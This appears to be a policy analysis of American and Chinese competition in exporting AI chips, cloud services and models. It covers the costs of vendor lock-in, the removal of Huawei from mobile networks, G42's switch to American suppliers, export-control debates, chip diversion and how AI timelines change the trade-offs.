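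A customer that rents chips through a cloud provider avoids the loss on hardware, and one that rents only bare machines can leave when the contract ends. But most government customers also use the provider's databases, security tools and applications, which are harder to leave. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues that this makes cloud services "stickier" than chip sales. A country that buys only American chips can run a Chinese company's cloud software on them, whereas a rival to an American cloud service has to replace several layers at once. IFP bases this on how cloud businesses work, not on government contract renewal rates. France moved its Health Data Hub off Microsoft's cloud after years of argument.

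Data-residency rules, which require some records to stay in the country, favour cloud companies that already have a data centre there. Huawei has this advantage in Egypt and Saudi Arabia. The rules tie the data to a place rather than to a company, so a competitor can enter by opening or leasing a site. But in a small country with only one foreign cloud provider, the government may have no second site to move its records to.

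Applications probably bind a government to a supplier most strongly. Huawei's bid in Egypt included software that would check images of people and vehicles against the national population database. Replacing such a system would be harder than replacing the chips it runs on, because the government would have to reconnect the database, retrain users and check that the new software recognised people at least as reliably as the old.

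Staff also get used to one supplier's tools. In *America has a plan to win the AI export race* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Matthew Rose argues that countries with Chinese systems train their engineers on Chinese tools and sign maintenance contracts with Chinese firms. He says a choice of vendor becomes "nearly impossible to reverse" once the infrastructure exists, but he doesn't estimate the cost of reversing it. Rose is an executive at Snowflake, a data company that leads one of the consortia in the US exports programme. His argument is more plausible for a hospital system connected to millions of patient records than for a building full of chips.

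Open-weight models create the weakest tie to a supplier. A government can download one, keep its own copy and run it on American or Chinese chips. It can also replace a Chinese model with an American one without changing the hardware, although it must test its applications again and may have to retrain the new model on local material. A closed model runs only where its developer allows. For countries that had built services on Anthropic's latest models, the danger was losing their supplier rather than being stuck with it. They lost access to the models in June 2026 when the Commerce Department intervened.

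### An illustrative example

Suppose a government spends $494 million on AI accelerators, the size of Malaysia's planned budget. The chips last five years, lose value evenly and have no resale value. Moving the software to another company's chips costs 10 percent of the purchase price. These numbers are illustrative and are not from an actual contract.

If the government switches suppliers after two years, it gives up the remaining three-fifths of the chips' useful life, worth about $296 million. Porting the software costs another $49 million, for a total of about $346 million. If it waits until the chips need replacing at five years, it pays only the $49 million. Most of the lock-in therefore disappears within five years.

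The porting cost decides what remains.

| Porting cost, as a share of the fleet's price | Cost of leaving after two years | Cost of leaving at replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $306 million | $10 million |
| 10% | $346 million | $49 million |
| 30% | $445 million | $148 million |
| 60% | $593 million | $296 million |

When the chips wear out, the government compares the price of a new fleet from its present supplier with the price of a rival's fleet plus the cost of porting. Lock-in outlasts the first generation of hardware if porting costs more than the government would save by buying from the rival. A rival that is 15 percent cheaper wins the order if porting costs 10 percent of the present supplier's price, but loses it if porting costs 30 percent, unless the government expects to save at least another 15 percent on a later fleet.

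The porting cost may also grow as a government writes more software. In this example, the unused value of the chips falls by about $99 million a year. If the porting cost rose by more than that each year, leaving would become more expensive even as the chips aged. Few governments are likely to write that much chip-specific code, but a national AI lab might.

Current prices suggest that Huawei would struggle to keep a customer it won early. The new price of Huawei's Ascend 950DT in China may be about $32,000. If so, Nvidia's B300 provides the same memory bandwidth for nearly 40 percent less. A government replacing its Ascend chips would therefore save money by switching to Nvidia, unless porting its software cost nearly 40 percent of the price of a new Ascend fleet. Huawei could keep the customer with a discount, but it would have to offer one again at each replacement.

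Leaving early also costs less than the table shows if chips keep improving. CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate that the performance of machine-learning hardware doubles every 1.9 years. If the price of each chip stays the same, replacing the three lost years of computing would cost about $143 million instead of $296 million, bringing the total cost of leaving after two years to about $192 million.

Even then, the government would have little economic reason to leave early. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that a firm keeps old equipment as long as running it costs less than buying and running something new. At $40,000 a chip, the original fleet would have about 12,000 chips and use about $17 million of electricity a year, at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. An equally powerful new fleet would cost about $48 million a year over its life, plus electricity. A government that scraps working chips after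 two years is probably doing so for security or political reasons.

### What it cost to remove Huawei from mobile networks

People who warn about lock-in often point to Huawei's mobile networks. The United States and Britain have both spent years removing Huawei equipment, so the cost of reversing an early choice is known there in some detail.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Law enacted in 2020 | Government decision in July 2020 |
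| Estimated cost | $4.98 billion, for the operators in the programme | Up to £2 billion, for operators |
| Main deadline | May 2026, with extensions for many operators | End of 2027 for 5G networks |
| Progress | 53 of 126 projects certified complete by June 2026 | BT had finished removing Huawei from its 5G radio network by March 2026 |

The American figures come from the *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), a progress report to Congress by the FCC, the telecoms regulator. The programme mainly helps operators with no more than 2 million customers and covers equipment from Huawei and other suppliers that the government considers a security risk. Congress first provided $1.9 billion, which was $3.08 billion less than the programme needed. The FCC did not borrow the rest until March 2025, so lack of money accounts for much of the delay. Operators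 also reported bad weather and shortages of labour and equipment. According to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026), the FCC repaid the loan in September with money from selling radio frequencies.

The British government first capped Huawei's share of the less sensitive parts of 5G networks at 35 percent. It then ordered the complete removal of Huawei equipment because new American sanctions had cut the company off from chip technology and British experts could no longer vouch for its equipment (UK government, *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*, 2020). Britain's large operators paid for the removal themselves. Matt Warman, a digital minister, confirmed the £2 billion cost estimate in a written answer and said the removal could delay 5G by two to three years (reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2020).

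The deadlines slipped slightly. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) reports that ministers moved the deadline for the network core, the central equipment that manages traffic, from January to December 2023 because some operators feared outages. Data Center Dynamics' *BT edges closer to Huawei removal from core network* reports that BT had removed 99 percent of the equipment when it missed the new deadline, and that it had estimated leaving Huawei would cost about £500 million between 2020 and 2025. By March 2026, BT had also removed most of Huawei's equipment from its 4G network, according to its technology chief in The Mainstream's *BT CTO says Ericsson and Nokia stepped up after Huawei exit* (2026).

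BT's experience also shows how lock-in can pass from one generation of equipment to the next, since a company that bought Huawei's 4G equipment had a strong technical reason to buy its 5G equipment. Huawei had supplied about two-thirds of BT's 4G radio network. BT told a UK Parliament committee that most of its first 5G equipment came from Huawei because early 5G ran on top of the existing 4G network. Vodafone used one supplier for 2G, 3G and 4G at each base station.

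A new AI cluster doesn't have to work with the old one in this way. A government can put Nvidia chips in one building and Ascend chips in another, then move its work across gradually. There are also fewer sites to change, since the chips are in a few data centres instead of on thousands of masts. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, describes how new railways nearly always adopted the track gauge of the lines they joined, since trains had to pass from one to the other. Two countries, however, can exchange data and models without owning the same chips.

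AI chips are harder to replace than phone network equipment in one respect, because Nvidia and Huawei have no common standard for programming their chips. A government with a lot of chip-specific software would have to pay to port it if it switched from one to the other. Phones work with both Huawei and Ericsson networks because the industry has common standards, so BT's customers didn't need new phones when it changed supplier.

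Judging by the mobile cases, an AI purchase is unlikely to bind a rich country for more than about six years. BT rebuilt its 5G radio network in less time than that, and a generation of AI chips lasts about as long. Poorer countries may stay with a supplier for much longer. The US government needed nearly $5 billion to help operators, most of them small, leave their suppliers, and a government without that money may keep equipment it would prefer to replace.

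### G42's change of supplier

G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company, gave up Chinese suppliers to get American ones. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not keep working with both sides. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, backed by security commitments to the American and Emirati governments.

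G42 removed its Chinese equipment to get access to better chips. The 2025 plans reportedly gave it about 100,000 American chips a year, which would cost about $4 billion at $40,000 each. G42 has not published the cost of the removal, but it could have spent hundreds of millions of dollars and still found the change worthwhile. It also had no large stock of Ascend chips to write off, so its experience is weak evidence of how hard switching would be for a country that has built its AI services on them.

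The United States persuaded G42 to leave its Chinese suppliers before it could deliver all the chips G42 wanted. Washington authorised 35,000 Nvidia chips for the company in November 2025, almost two years after Peng's announcement, although Microsoft was already running American chips in the Emirates. IFP says American officials spent a year on intensive talks with the Emirates before President Trump's visit in May 2025, and doubts that they could do the same for dozens of countries at once.

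### Buying from both sides

G42's decision did not bind the whole of the UAE. Alibaba still has data centres in Dubai. Saudi Arabia has permission to buy Nvidia chips but still hosts a Huawei cloud region. Governments in the Gulf can buy their most powerful chips from American companies and still use Chinese companies for ordinary cloud services.

Southeast Asia also has a mix of American and Chinese companies. CSIS describes a $4.3 billion partnership between Nvidia and the Malaysian company YTL to build supercomputers and cloud services. It also expected China's ByteDance to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. Private companies made these deals, but the Malaysian government is now planning separate American and Chinese systems for its own data.

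Keeping two suppliers costs money even if a country never leaves either. In the illustrative example, a government that made all its software run on both companies' chips would pay the $49 million porting cost at the start. It would save more than it spent on porting if threatening to give its next order to the other company won a discount of more than 10 percent on a second fleet as expensive as the first. The American financing offered to Malaysia after it considered Huawei shows that a credible alternative has value, although the financing was not a discount.

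Buying from both American and Chinese suppliers also limits what each supplier learns and controls. Malaysia could keep classified records on one system and public services on the other. It would need two sets of specialists and a safe way to move data between the systems. A small government may find these harder to provide than the money.

### Dependence without alignment

A country can depend on another country's technology without siding with it politically. Britain was a close American ally while Huawei supplied most of BT's 4G radio network. When American sanctions made Huawei's equipment harder to trust, Britain removed it, despite the cost. The Emirates have accepted American security conditions to get American chips, but they have kept their ties with China.

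In these cases, political and commercial interests affected the choice of supplier more than the supplier affected the country's politics. But there are only two cases, and both are rich American partners, which makes this result more likely. A government that borrowed from China to build its network and needs Huawei's engineers to keep it running might be more reluctant to oppose Beijing. Sales figures alone also can't show whether a partner will enforce American export controls or reject Chinese technology elsewhere.

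Dependence may also push governments to look for other suppliers. In 2020 Britain advised its fibre broadband operators to stop buying new Huawei equipment, but expected to give them up to two years to do so, partly to keep them from relying on a single supplier. IFP sees the same concern behind many "sovereign AI" projects. It argues that countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria have strong reasons to deal with both Washington and Beijing, and may see an attempt to bind them long-term as coercion. An American package designed to make leaving expensive could therefore deter customers from signing.

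In a related prediction, CSIS expected the Biden administration's caps on chip exports to move middle-tier countries towards open-source models, partly because the rule restricted the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights. China, as the leading publisher of open models, would have benefited. The Trump administration withdrew the rule before anyone could test the prediction, but the June cut-off of Anthropic's models gave foreign governments a similar reason to keep an open model in reserve.

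Most countries can diversify their models and cloud providers much more easily than their chips. A government can replace an American chatbot with an open-weight model and move its data to a local company, yet still need Nvidia or Huawei when its accelerators wear out. If the chips that Washington authorised for G42 and Humain in November 2025 last five years, the two companies will have to start choosing replacements around 2030. By then, Huawei hopes to be selling chips several times as powerful as today's.

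## Should the United States sell faster, or hold out for stricter terms?

For most partners, the United States should make licensing decisions faster and keep strict security conditions. Gulf buyers have accepted such conditions, and China cannot yet replace a large American order, so the United States probably loses few sales because of the conditions. It loses more because of slow licensing. The answer could change if China had many chips to export by 2028, and it is already different for projects small enough for Huawei to supply today.

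"Strict terms" can mean that Washington restricts sales to China, caps sales to partners, requires security measures at partners' data centres, or makes partners drop Chinese suppliers. Someone can support one of these policies and oppose another. Besides Sacks, Huang and McGuire, the main voices are Sam Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil, who wrote the Just Security critique of the exports programme, and Barath Harithas, who wrote the CSIS study of the Diffusion Rule.

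| | Sales to partners | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks (June 2025) | As many as possible, with stated security requirements | No leading-edge chips |
| Jensen Huang | Build the world's AI infrastructure on American technology | Yes, within limits set by the government |
| Chris McGuire | Not his main subject | Keep the controls |
| Winter-Levy and Tawil | Support deals in contested countries that companies would not make alone | Not their main subject |
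| Barath Harithas | Higher caps and a clear way to qualify for more | Keep the controls and enforce them better |

Sacks and McGuire disagree less than it may seem. In mid-2025 Sacks, like McGuire, wanted to keep the best chips from China, and McGuire's argument is compatible with selling quickly to partners.

### The case for selling quickly

Sacks said in June 2025 that Americans would regret it if they did not "saturate the global demand while we have this market to ourselves", according to Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition* (2025). He estimated that Nvidia was one and a half to two years ahead of Huawei. In MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions*, he said that diffusion "is how technology companies win".

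Early market share could bring lasting benefits. Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) describes how American companies could spend their foreign earnings on research, and how their systems abroad would give the US government influence when other countries write rules on data and model safety.

Huang goes further than Sacks did, because he also wants to sell to China. He told the Senate Banking Committee that the United States is "best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He also said Americans should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than people in any other country.

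This argument assumes that a buyer who has to wait will turn to Huawei. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics makes that case in *America's sanctions are now China's Huawei sales pitch* (Washington Examiner, 2026), writing that American licensing delays create demand for other suppliers. He adds that the time gained by restricting China is useful only if the United States uses it to expand industrial capacity and win foreign buyers.

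There is little evidence of a rush to Huawei. No foreign sale of its Ascend chips has been confirmed, and Nvidia's lead looks longer than Sacks thought, since Huawei's chips are still slower than the chip Nvidia shipped in 2022. American companies also started from a strong position. IFP says they accounted for more than half of all investment in AI data centres outside the United States in 2025.

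Faster licensing also can't create more chips. CNAS describes chip production as a binding constraint on AI construction in 2026. If Nvidia can sell everything it makes, a quicker licence for Egypt changes who gets American chips, but not how many the United States sells. That can still be worthwhile if Washington cares more about supplying Egypt than about supplying the customer who then has to wait.

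Speed may matter more for models than for chips. *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, cites Transsion, Africa's largest smartphone company, which built DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models into its phones in 2025. The institute says more than 40 percent of Africa's smartphone users now have a Chinese model by default. Many may never use it, but China reached them without selling Africa any AI chips, so faster chip licences would not have prevented this.

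### The case for keeping the controls

McGuire argues that Huawei's weakness "is evidence that the controls are working", not a reason to loosen controls on China. He also expects China's shortage to get worse, because the computing power needed to train a leading model has grown about 4.2 times a year since 2018, much faster than he expects Chinese chip output to grow. Washington therefore has time, unless it gives away its advantage by selling China the chips it lacks.

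His main worry was the H200. He calculated that 3 million of them in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could otherwise produce before 2028 or 2029. According to Albergotti (2025), in *The biggest fear in the AI race*, executives at leading American AI companies feared that Chinese firms would put the chips in data centres around the world and undercut American prices for running models. White House officials replied that China would receive too few H200s for this to matter.

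The officials were right about the numbers. Licensed sales in Nvidia's third quarter came to only about 3 percent of McGuire's scenario. But nobody has tested whether large sales would have the effect he feared.

McGuire predicted Beijing's behaviour less well. He wrote that its refusal of Nvidia's weaker H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips, but when Washington approved better ones, Beijing restricted those too. Because few chips get in, American sales to China are less dangerous than McGuire feared and less useful than Huang hopes.

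The America First Policy Institute proposes prolonging China's chip shortage by banning sales to China of immersion lithography machines, the older type that SMIC uses to make Huawei's chips. It cites a congressional report that China accounted for 70 percent of leading maker ASML's sales of these machines in 2024. The ban would need Dutch and Japanese support, and it would do little about the machines already in China.

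### The case for using the lead to win commitments

Winter-Levy and Tawil accept that the United States should promote exports, but think it should support only deals that would not happen otherwise. They call this test additionality: "does federal support actually change what happens?" They doubt that the first project marketed under the exports programme needed the help. It was a data centre in South Korea, a close ally with a strong technology industry and existing American suppliers.

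They would have officials look for a serious customer in a geopolitical "swing state", with a use for AI that would be hard to move to another supplier later, and ask exporters what exactly is blocking the deal. The government can provide a missing loan guarantee, but if the customer has no use for the data centre, the guarantee would only help build one that stands empty.

Two estimates of the benefits of federal support show why the test matters. IFP cites data from the US Trade and Development Agency that each dollar the agency spent in 2024 generated $231 in American exports. The America First Policy Institute cites a study that found the Export-Import Bank, which lends to foreign buyers, increased exports by $4.50 for each dollar. The agencies do different work, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the smaller figure is an estimate of exports that the bank caused, while the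 larger may include sales that companies would have made anyway.

Think tanks have proposed several changes to the programme.

| Proposal | Supporters | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on contested markets such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia | IFP, and CNAS and Just Security in general terms | Support goes to allies that would buy American anyway |
| Let American companies apply without a consortium | IFP | Unclear leadership and responsibility |
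| Offer small packages and cloud services as well as whole data centres | IFP | Many countries don't need a large site |
| Use common technical standards so customers can change vendors | CNAS | Fear of dependence |
| Reserve $75 billion of federal lending and investment | America First Policy Institute | Energy and mineral projects compete for the same money |
| Publish how quickly sites open, how busy they are and whether customers renew | IFP | Announcements that lead to nothing |

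The government has already moved towards smaller packages by opening the programme to single deals.

Money will still limit the programme. The two federal lenders have about $305 billion to commit over six years for projects of every kind, while the large American cloud companies expected to invest about $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. Spread over six years, the proposed $75 billion would be $12.5 billion a year, roughly the price of the 300,000 chips in the Qatar agreement. That could make a difference in several poorer countries, especially as federal lenders usually share the cost with private investors.

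Winter-Levy and Tawil admit that their approach has a built-in difficulty, because the deals that most need government help often have the weakest business case. IFP's example is a one-gigawatt data centre that Microsoft and G42 planned in Kenya. The project has reportedly stalled, and IFP would have offered Kenya something smaller.

Their approach also requires officials to judge markets well, and they warn that officials may misread what a partner wants. They suggest that the government write down the partner's requirements, collect bids from American companies and let the partner choose. Omaar, in *Comments to ITA on the AI Exports Program*, wants the government to help companies export without becoming a gatekeeper. The bidding procedure might address both concerns if companies remained free to sell without it.

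### The case against caps and forced choices

Harithas argued in early 2025 that caps would work at first and then fail. He predicted that countries would comply in public and buy whatever the rule allowed, while the richer ones began developing simpler chips for particular tasks, perhaps using the open-source RISC-V design. He called it naive to expect them to "meekly accept dependency or permanent subordination".

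He thought the caps would last only as long as complying cost less than switching, the alternatives remained too inefficient, and China developed its own stack more slowly than Washington expected.

Nobody can test this prediction because the Trump administration withdrew the rule, which Harithas had expected it to keep and expand. Countries that want independent chips would still face some of the same obstacles as Huawei. A country can design a modest chip, but it must also find a factory to make it and suppliers of memory, and American rules and a global memory shortage affect both.

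IFP writes that most countries want "American technology, but not American dependency", and partners' actions suggest that they object more to dependence than to security checks. Malaysia insists on setting its own technology policy, yet it promised to comply with export controls. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have accepted American monitoring of their chips.

A demand to remove Chinese suppliers is harder for some of these governments to accept. G42 agreed to it in return for access to American chips, but Malaysia is planning one Chinese and one American system. If Washington had insisted on an American system alone, it might have lost its share of the project. Harithas would keep enforcement strict and give partners clearer ways to earn larger allowances, so his criticism applies mainly to the caps and the ranking of countries.

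### Do controls slow or spur Chinese chipmaking?

Huang has long argued that export controls strengthen the Chinese companies they are meant to restrain. "Shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad," he said on an earnings call in 2025, as quoted in ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Nvidia would gain from looser controls, since Huang values China's AI market at $50 billion.

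Some people without Nvidia's commercial interest agree. Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, argues that Washington is creating the rival it fears by pushing Chinese firms towards local suppliers. He points to the $47 billion semiconductor fund that China launched in May 2024. Stout reports a similar view from Huawei's chairman, who believes the controls have done little to hold China back and have led the company and the state to invest more. Zhang (2026), in *Nvidia CEO’s exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who said tighter curbs could prompt more domestic innovation.

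Huawei and Beijing would benefit if Washington believed this and gave up the controls, but the claim may still be true. The American measures probably did increase Chinese investment. Harithas traces China's drive for self-sufficiency to the sanctions on Huawei and ZTE, another telecoms company, which shocked people in China in 2019.

But more investment doesn't always mean more chips, because controls on manufacturing equipment and high-bandwidth memory limit what Chinese factories can make. Gregory Allen, a CSIS adviser quoted by Albergotti, said export controls are why "Huawei chips are lousy".

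Bans on selling finished chips, by contrast, deprive Chinese AI companies of computing power but protect Huawei from its strongest competitor. Sriram Krishnan, who worked for Sacks at the White House, argued that selling older American chips to China would cut Huawei's revenue and slow its progress, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). Officials told Albergotti that they planned to keep approved Chinese buyers about 18 months behind the best chips and "hooked" on American technology.

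The argument that US sales would take revenue from Huawei is weak during a shortage. The 850,000 H200s that Washington was prepared to allow would have cost Chinese buyers $21 billion to $26 billion, at $25,000 to $30,000 each. That is about twice what Huawei expects to earn from AI processors in 2026. But Huawei can't fill the orders it has, so it would probably have lost few sales. The argument will become stronger if Huawei ever has chips it can't sell.

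The software argument is better. Huawei's CANN software improves when Chinese engineers have to use it, and large H200 sales would have let more of them stay with Nvidia's CUDA. Beijing seems to agree, because it discouraged the purchases. But a plan to keep China dependent on American chips can't work if China's government limits how many its companies can buy.

The evidence supports keeping controls on equipment and memory, which directly restrict Chinese output. It is less clear on whether to ban finished chips. A ban keeps computing power out of China but gives up some US influence over Chinese software.

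### Do small Chinese exports matter?

Stout accepts that Huawei's bid in Egypt involves little computing power. He thinks it matters because a first installation trains workers, creates maintenance contracts and makes the next sale easier, as happened with Huawei's telecoms equipment. McGuire measures the contest in total computing power, and by that measure the bid is very small.

Both can be right because they are measuring different things. 2,008 Ascend chips make no difference if Washington wants most of the world's AI to run on American chips, but one small sale can defeat the aim of keeping Chinese surveillance software out of a government's security services.

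Washington therefore has little reason to compete for every small order. It has more reason to compete when the system would hold government records or run for decades, and a fast American offer in those cases would need only a few hundred chips.

### What do security conditions cost in lost sales?

The America First Policy Institute cites an estimate that software for verifying the location of AI chips would cost as little as $1 million over several years. The software measures how long a chip takes to answer signals from computers in known places. The institute would also require data centres with the computing power of at least about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips to check who their customers are.

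Location checks can't show whether a Chinese company is using a chip over the internet. An operator could monitor how much data moves between racks, because training moves far more than inference does, but customers might be able to disguise their work. For countries that are not close allies, IFP prefers American-operated cloud services, because the operator can see who the customers are and cut them off. However, many governments want to control their own computing, and this arrangement doesn't let them.

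No buyer is publicly known to have rejected American chips because of security conditions. Failed deals often stay private, so this is only moderate evidence that the conditions don't drive buyers away. Delay is probably a bigger problem than the conditions. G42 and Humain waited six months for their first authorisations, and Qatar waited 18.

Weak checks can also slow sales later. Nvidia sold more than $800 million of chips to Megaspeed after putting the company on its own block list, according to *Jensen Huang acknowledges some Nvidia chips were diverted to China* (Deutscher, 2026). At $40,000 each, that would be 20,000 chips, ten times the number in Huawei's Egyptian bid. There is no public count of how many reached China. Huang testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

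The political reaction was quick. On 13 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was fighting publicly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, accusing him of failing to keep Nvidia's best chips from China (PBS News' *Bessent accuses Lutnick of failing to prevent China from obtaining Nvidia chips*, 2026). Two days later the Commerce Department's export-control bureau released the new rule on remote access. According to its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

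Before November, Gulf buyers faced rigorous reviews while most shipments to Malaysia needed no licence, even though the America First Policy Institute considers Malaysia a hub for diversion. Morrison Foerster explains that the new rule requires licences for Malaysia too because of the diversion risk. Honest Malaysian buyers now have to wait, partly because earlier sellers didn't check their customers well enough.

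### How AI timelines change the stakes

The value of market share in 2030 depends on what AI can do before then. Writing in early 2025, Harithas noted that Washington might accept alienating partners if it expected artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) within two or three years, or by about 2027 or 2028. But if Washington wanted long-term control of the world's AI stack, he thought a policy that alienated partners could undermine that goal.

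If AI that can give a country a decisive military or economic advantage arrives by about 2028, the important factors would be which computers are running by then, who controls them and how secure the models on them are. Smuggled and rented chips would matter a lot because Chinese companies can use them now, while Egypt's Nvidia data centre would matter little because its first phase takes three years to build.

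Early arrival also weakens the case for selling H200s to China, because China would get the extra computing power immediately, while any damage to Huawei's business or software would take years to appear. In partner countries, early arrival strengthens the case for sites that American companies operate, such as those due to receive 200,000 of Qatar's chips, over sites whose security Washington can check only from outside.

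If such AI arrives in the mid-2030s or later, countries will have replaced today's chips at least once. Software, trained engineers and technical standards will then matter more than the first shipment. The America First Policy Institute recalls that Europe's GSM mobile phone standard beat a technically better American rival because more companies adopted it. GSM had more than 90 percent of the market by 2014, over a decade after the contest began.

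A longer timeline strengthens both Sacks's argument for winning customers early and Harithas's warning about resentment, since partners would have time to develop alternatives. Controls on chipmaking equipment remain valuable either way, but they matter most if the contest lasts into the 2030s because they take years to have their full effect.

### Fast sales and strict terms if Chinese supply comes early or late

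In a simple example, a partner orders 100,000 Nvidia chips. With light checks, a tenth of them end up serving Chinese companies in breach of American rules. Strict checks prevent this but raise the chance of losing the order by *p*. If one diverted chip does as much harm as losing the sale of *w* chips, light checks do as much harm as losing the sale of 10,000 × *w* chips. Strict checks lose the sale of an extra 100,000 × *p* chips on average, so they are better when *w* is greater than 10 × *p*.

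The risk of losing the order depends on whether China can offer a substitute. At the average for Nvidia's 2026 chips, the order provides 390,000 H100e. That equals 44 percent of Huawei's output in 2026, about 21 percent of China's projected output in 2028, and only 2 to 3 percent of Huawei's output in the optimistic case for 2030. The table uses a 5 percent risk of losing the order if Chinese supply comes late and 40 percent if it comes early. Both percentages are illustrations, not estimates from actual deals.

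| | Late Chinese supply | Early Chinese supply |
|---|---|---|
| Extra risk of losing the order | 5% | 40% |
| Strict checks are better if one diverted chip does more harm than | 0.5 lost sales | 4 lost sales |
| The same, if strict checks also delay delivery by a year | 2.4 lost sales | 5.2 lost sales |

In the last row, a year's delay reduces the order's value by one-fifth, on the assumption that the partner cares about its computing over the next five years. If Chinese supply comes late, the delay reduces that value by nearly four times as much as the risk of cancellation does. In that case, Washington would gain more by hiring licensing staff than by dropping its security conditions.

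AI timelines affect how much harm a diverted chip does. If decisive AI is two years away, one diverted chip could easily do more harm than five lost sales, and strict checks are the better choice in every case in the table. Fast sales with light checks look best if China can export early and decisive AI comes late.

China can in effect already fill orders as small as Egypt's. Washington could approve such orders quickly with basic checks, as the Diffusion Rule would have allowed, because China would gain little even if all the chips went missing. Smugglers could abuse quick approvals by splitting large orders among many small buyers, so officials would have to add up the purchases of related companies.

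### Which mistakes can Washington reverse?

The possible mistakes also differ in how easily the United States could correct them.

| Mistake | Can the United States reverse it? |
|---|---|
| Chips reach China illegally | Rarely, though their value falls as newer chips appear |
| Chinese factories receive advanced equipment | Hardly, but it can refuse spare parts and servicing |
| A thief copies a model from a weakly secured site | No |
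| A site has weak security but has lost nothing yet | Often, by requiring improvements before supplying more chips |
| A customer buys Chinese chips | Usually when the chips wear out, after about five years |
| A customer builds government services on Chinese software | Slowly and at high cost |
| Washington makes its terms too strict | Quickly on paper, though a partner may stay suspicious |

Washington abandoned the strict terms of the Diffusion Rule after four months. Some partners may remember how the rule ranked them, but several countries from its middle tier have since signed agreements with the United States.

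Diverted chips become less important with time. If the computing power needed for a leading training run keeps growing 4.2 times a year, a cluster large enough for such a run in 2026 will provide only about 6 percent of the computing power needed in 2028. But the chips would still be useful for running models, and if decisive AI arrived in those two years, they would already have done most of their damage.

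The order in which Washington acts matters because it can relax strict conditions later, once a partner has a good record, but it has less influence over chips that have already shipped. The main threat in the November rule, for example, is to restrict future exports.
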